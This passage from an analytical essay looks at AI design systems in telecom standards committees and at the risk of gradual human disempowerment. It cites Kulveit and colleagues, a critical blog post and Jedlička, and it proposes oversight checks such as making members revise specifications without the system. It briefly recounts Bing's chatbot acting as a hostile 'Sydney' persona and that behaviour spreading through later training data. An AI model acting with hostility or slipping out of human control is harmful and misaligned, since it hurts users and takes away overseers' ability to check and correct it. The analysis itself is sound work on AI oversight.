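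Using models from different suppliers wouldn't guarantee independence. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the press reported them and the text entered later training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. An adopted pilot pattern could spread in the same way, because 3GPP publishes its specifications and later models learn from them. To prevent this, companies would need checks that don't rely on models trained on the same material. A committee could also ask which model produced each proposal and treat matching answers from one model as a single piece of evidence.

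### Whether the system is only a tool

In all these cases, people do the work that requires knowledge of institutions. One could therefore say that the system is only a tool, and that asking about its influence makes no more sense than asking about a slide rule's.

This is a good answer to the claim that a sealed designer gains power it can use. The designer has no rights, isn't told when it succeeds, and can't change its behavior to exploit that success. Calling the designer an agent would also help the firm avoid responsibility for what it submits.

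It is a weaker answer to the claim that the system's choices have effects that nobody controls. The firm that submitted pattern A was using a tool, but it didn't choose the extra errors in the countryside and may not have known about them. An operator controls the result only if it can see the important alternatives and choose differently. The firm with the sealed designer could do so by asking for a second pattern, but the firm whose staff can no longer maintain the scheme could not. None of the five rivals could see that the others were about to submit the same design.

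The objection also exposes a gap in the safety proposal. If the operator does all the modelling, the operator and the system together still have an institutional model and can manoeuvre in a committee as well as any other company. Keeping institutional information out of the system makes it less able to plan for its own influence, but does little to limit what the operator can do with the system's designs.

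### Losing control without anyone seeking it

The tool objection assumes that if the system isn't pursuing power, somebody else must be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues dispute this for society as a whole. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and enforce the law. If AI systems take over the work, the institutions no longer need people, and voting, buying and protesting have less influence. Institutions can then drift away from what people want even while each AI system does its task as instructed, an outcome that they say "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme".

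Politicians could still make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the end of such a process, in which people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power passes to automated optimisation. The same could happen in a standards committee. Its members would still vote and its chair would still declare consensus, but the proposals, simulations and voting advice would all come from systems that nobody else could check.

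The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either AI systems that don't do what people want or a concentration of power among a few humans. Otherwise, people would still own the companies and collect the profits, and political leaders could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control. The post guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite a solution to technical alignment is roughly ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to well-aligned systems would be bad, since people often decide badly.

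In standards work, the post is probably right that somebody usually gains. The patent owner gains from the sealed designer, and when only one system can maintain a scheme, the firm that runs that system gains. The five-rivals case fits less well, because the committee would lose its independent checks even if each company's model did exactly what the company asked. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar point in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*: even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not solve problems that require collective action, such as stopping an arms race. The co-author was uncertain, and thought it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

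The two sides also disagree about whether people would react in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that new technologies usually provoke. Standards bodies already provide some evidence for this objection. IETF participants complained publicly about machine-written messages within a few years of chatbots becoming common, and ESTA banned AI from its standards work.

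So far, however, people have mostly objected to text that is tiresome to read. A good pilot pattern designed by a machine doesn't provoke that objection, and it becomes harder to replace with every release. A committee that wanted early warning could ask its members, once per release, to revise part of a specification without the system and record how long it took. If the work took three weeks in one release and five months in the next, the committee would know that it was losing the ability to work without the system while it still had engineers who could teach others.
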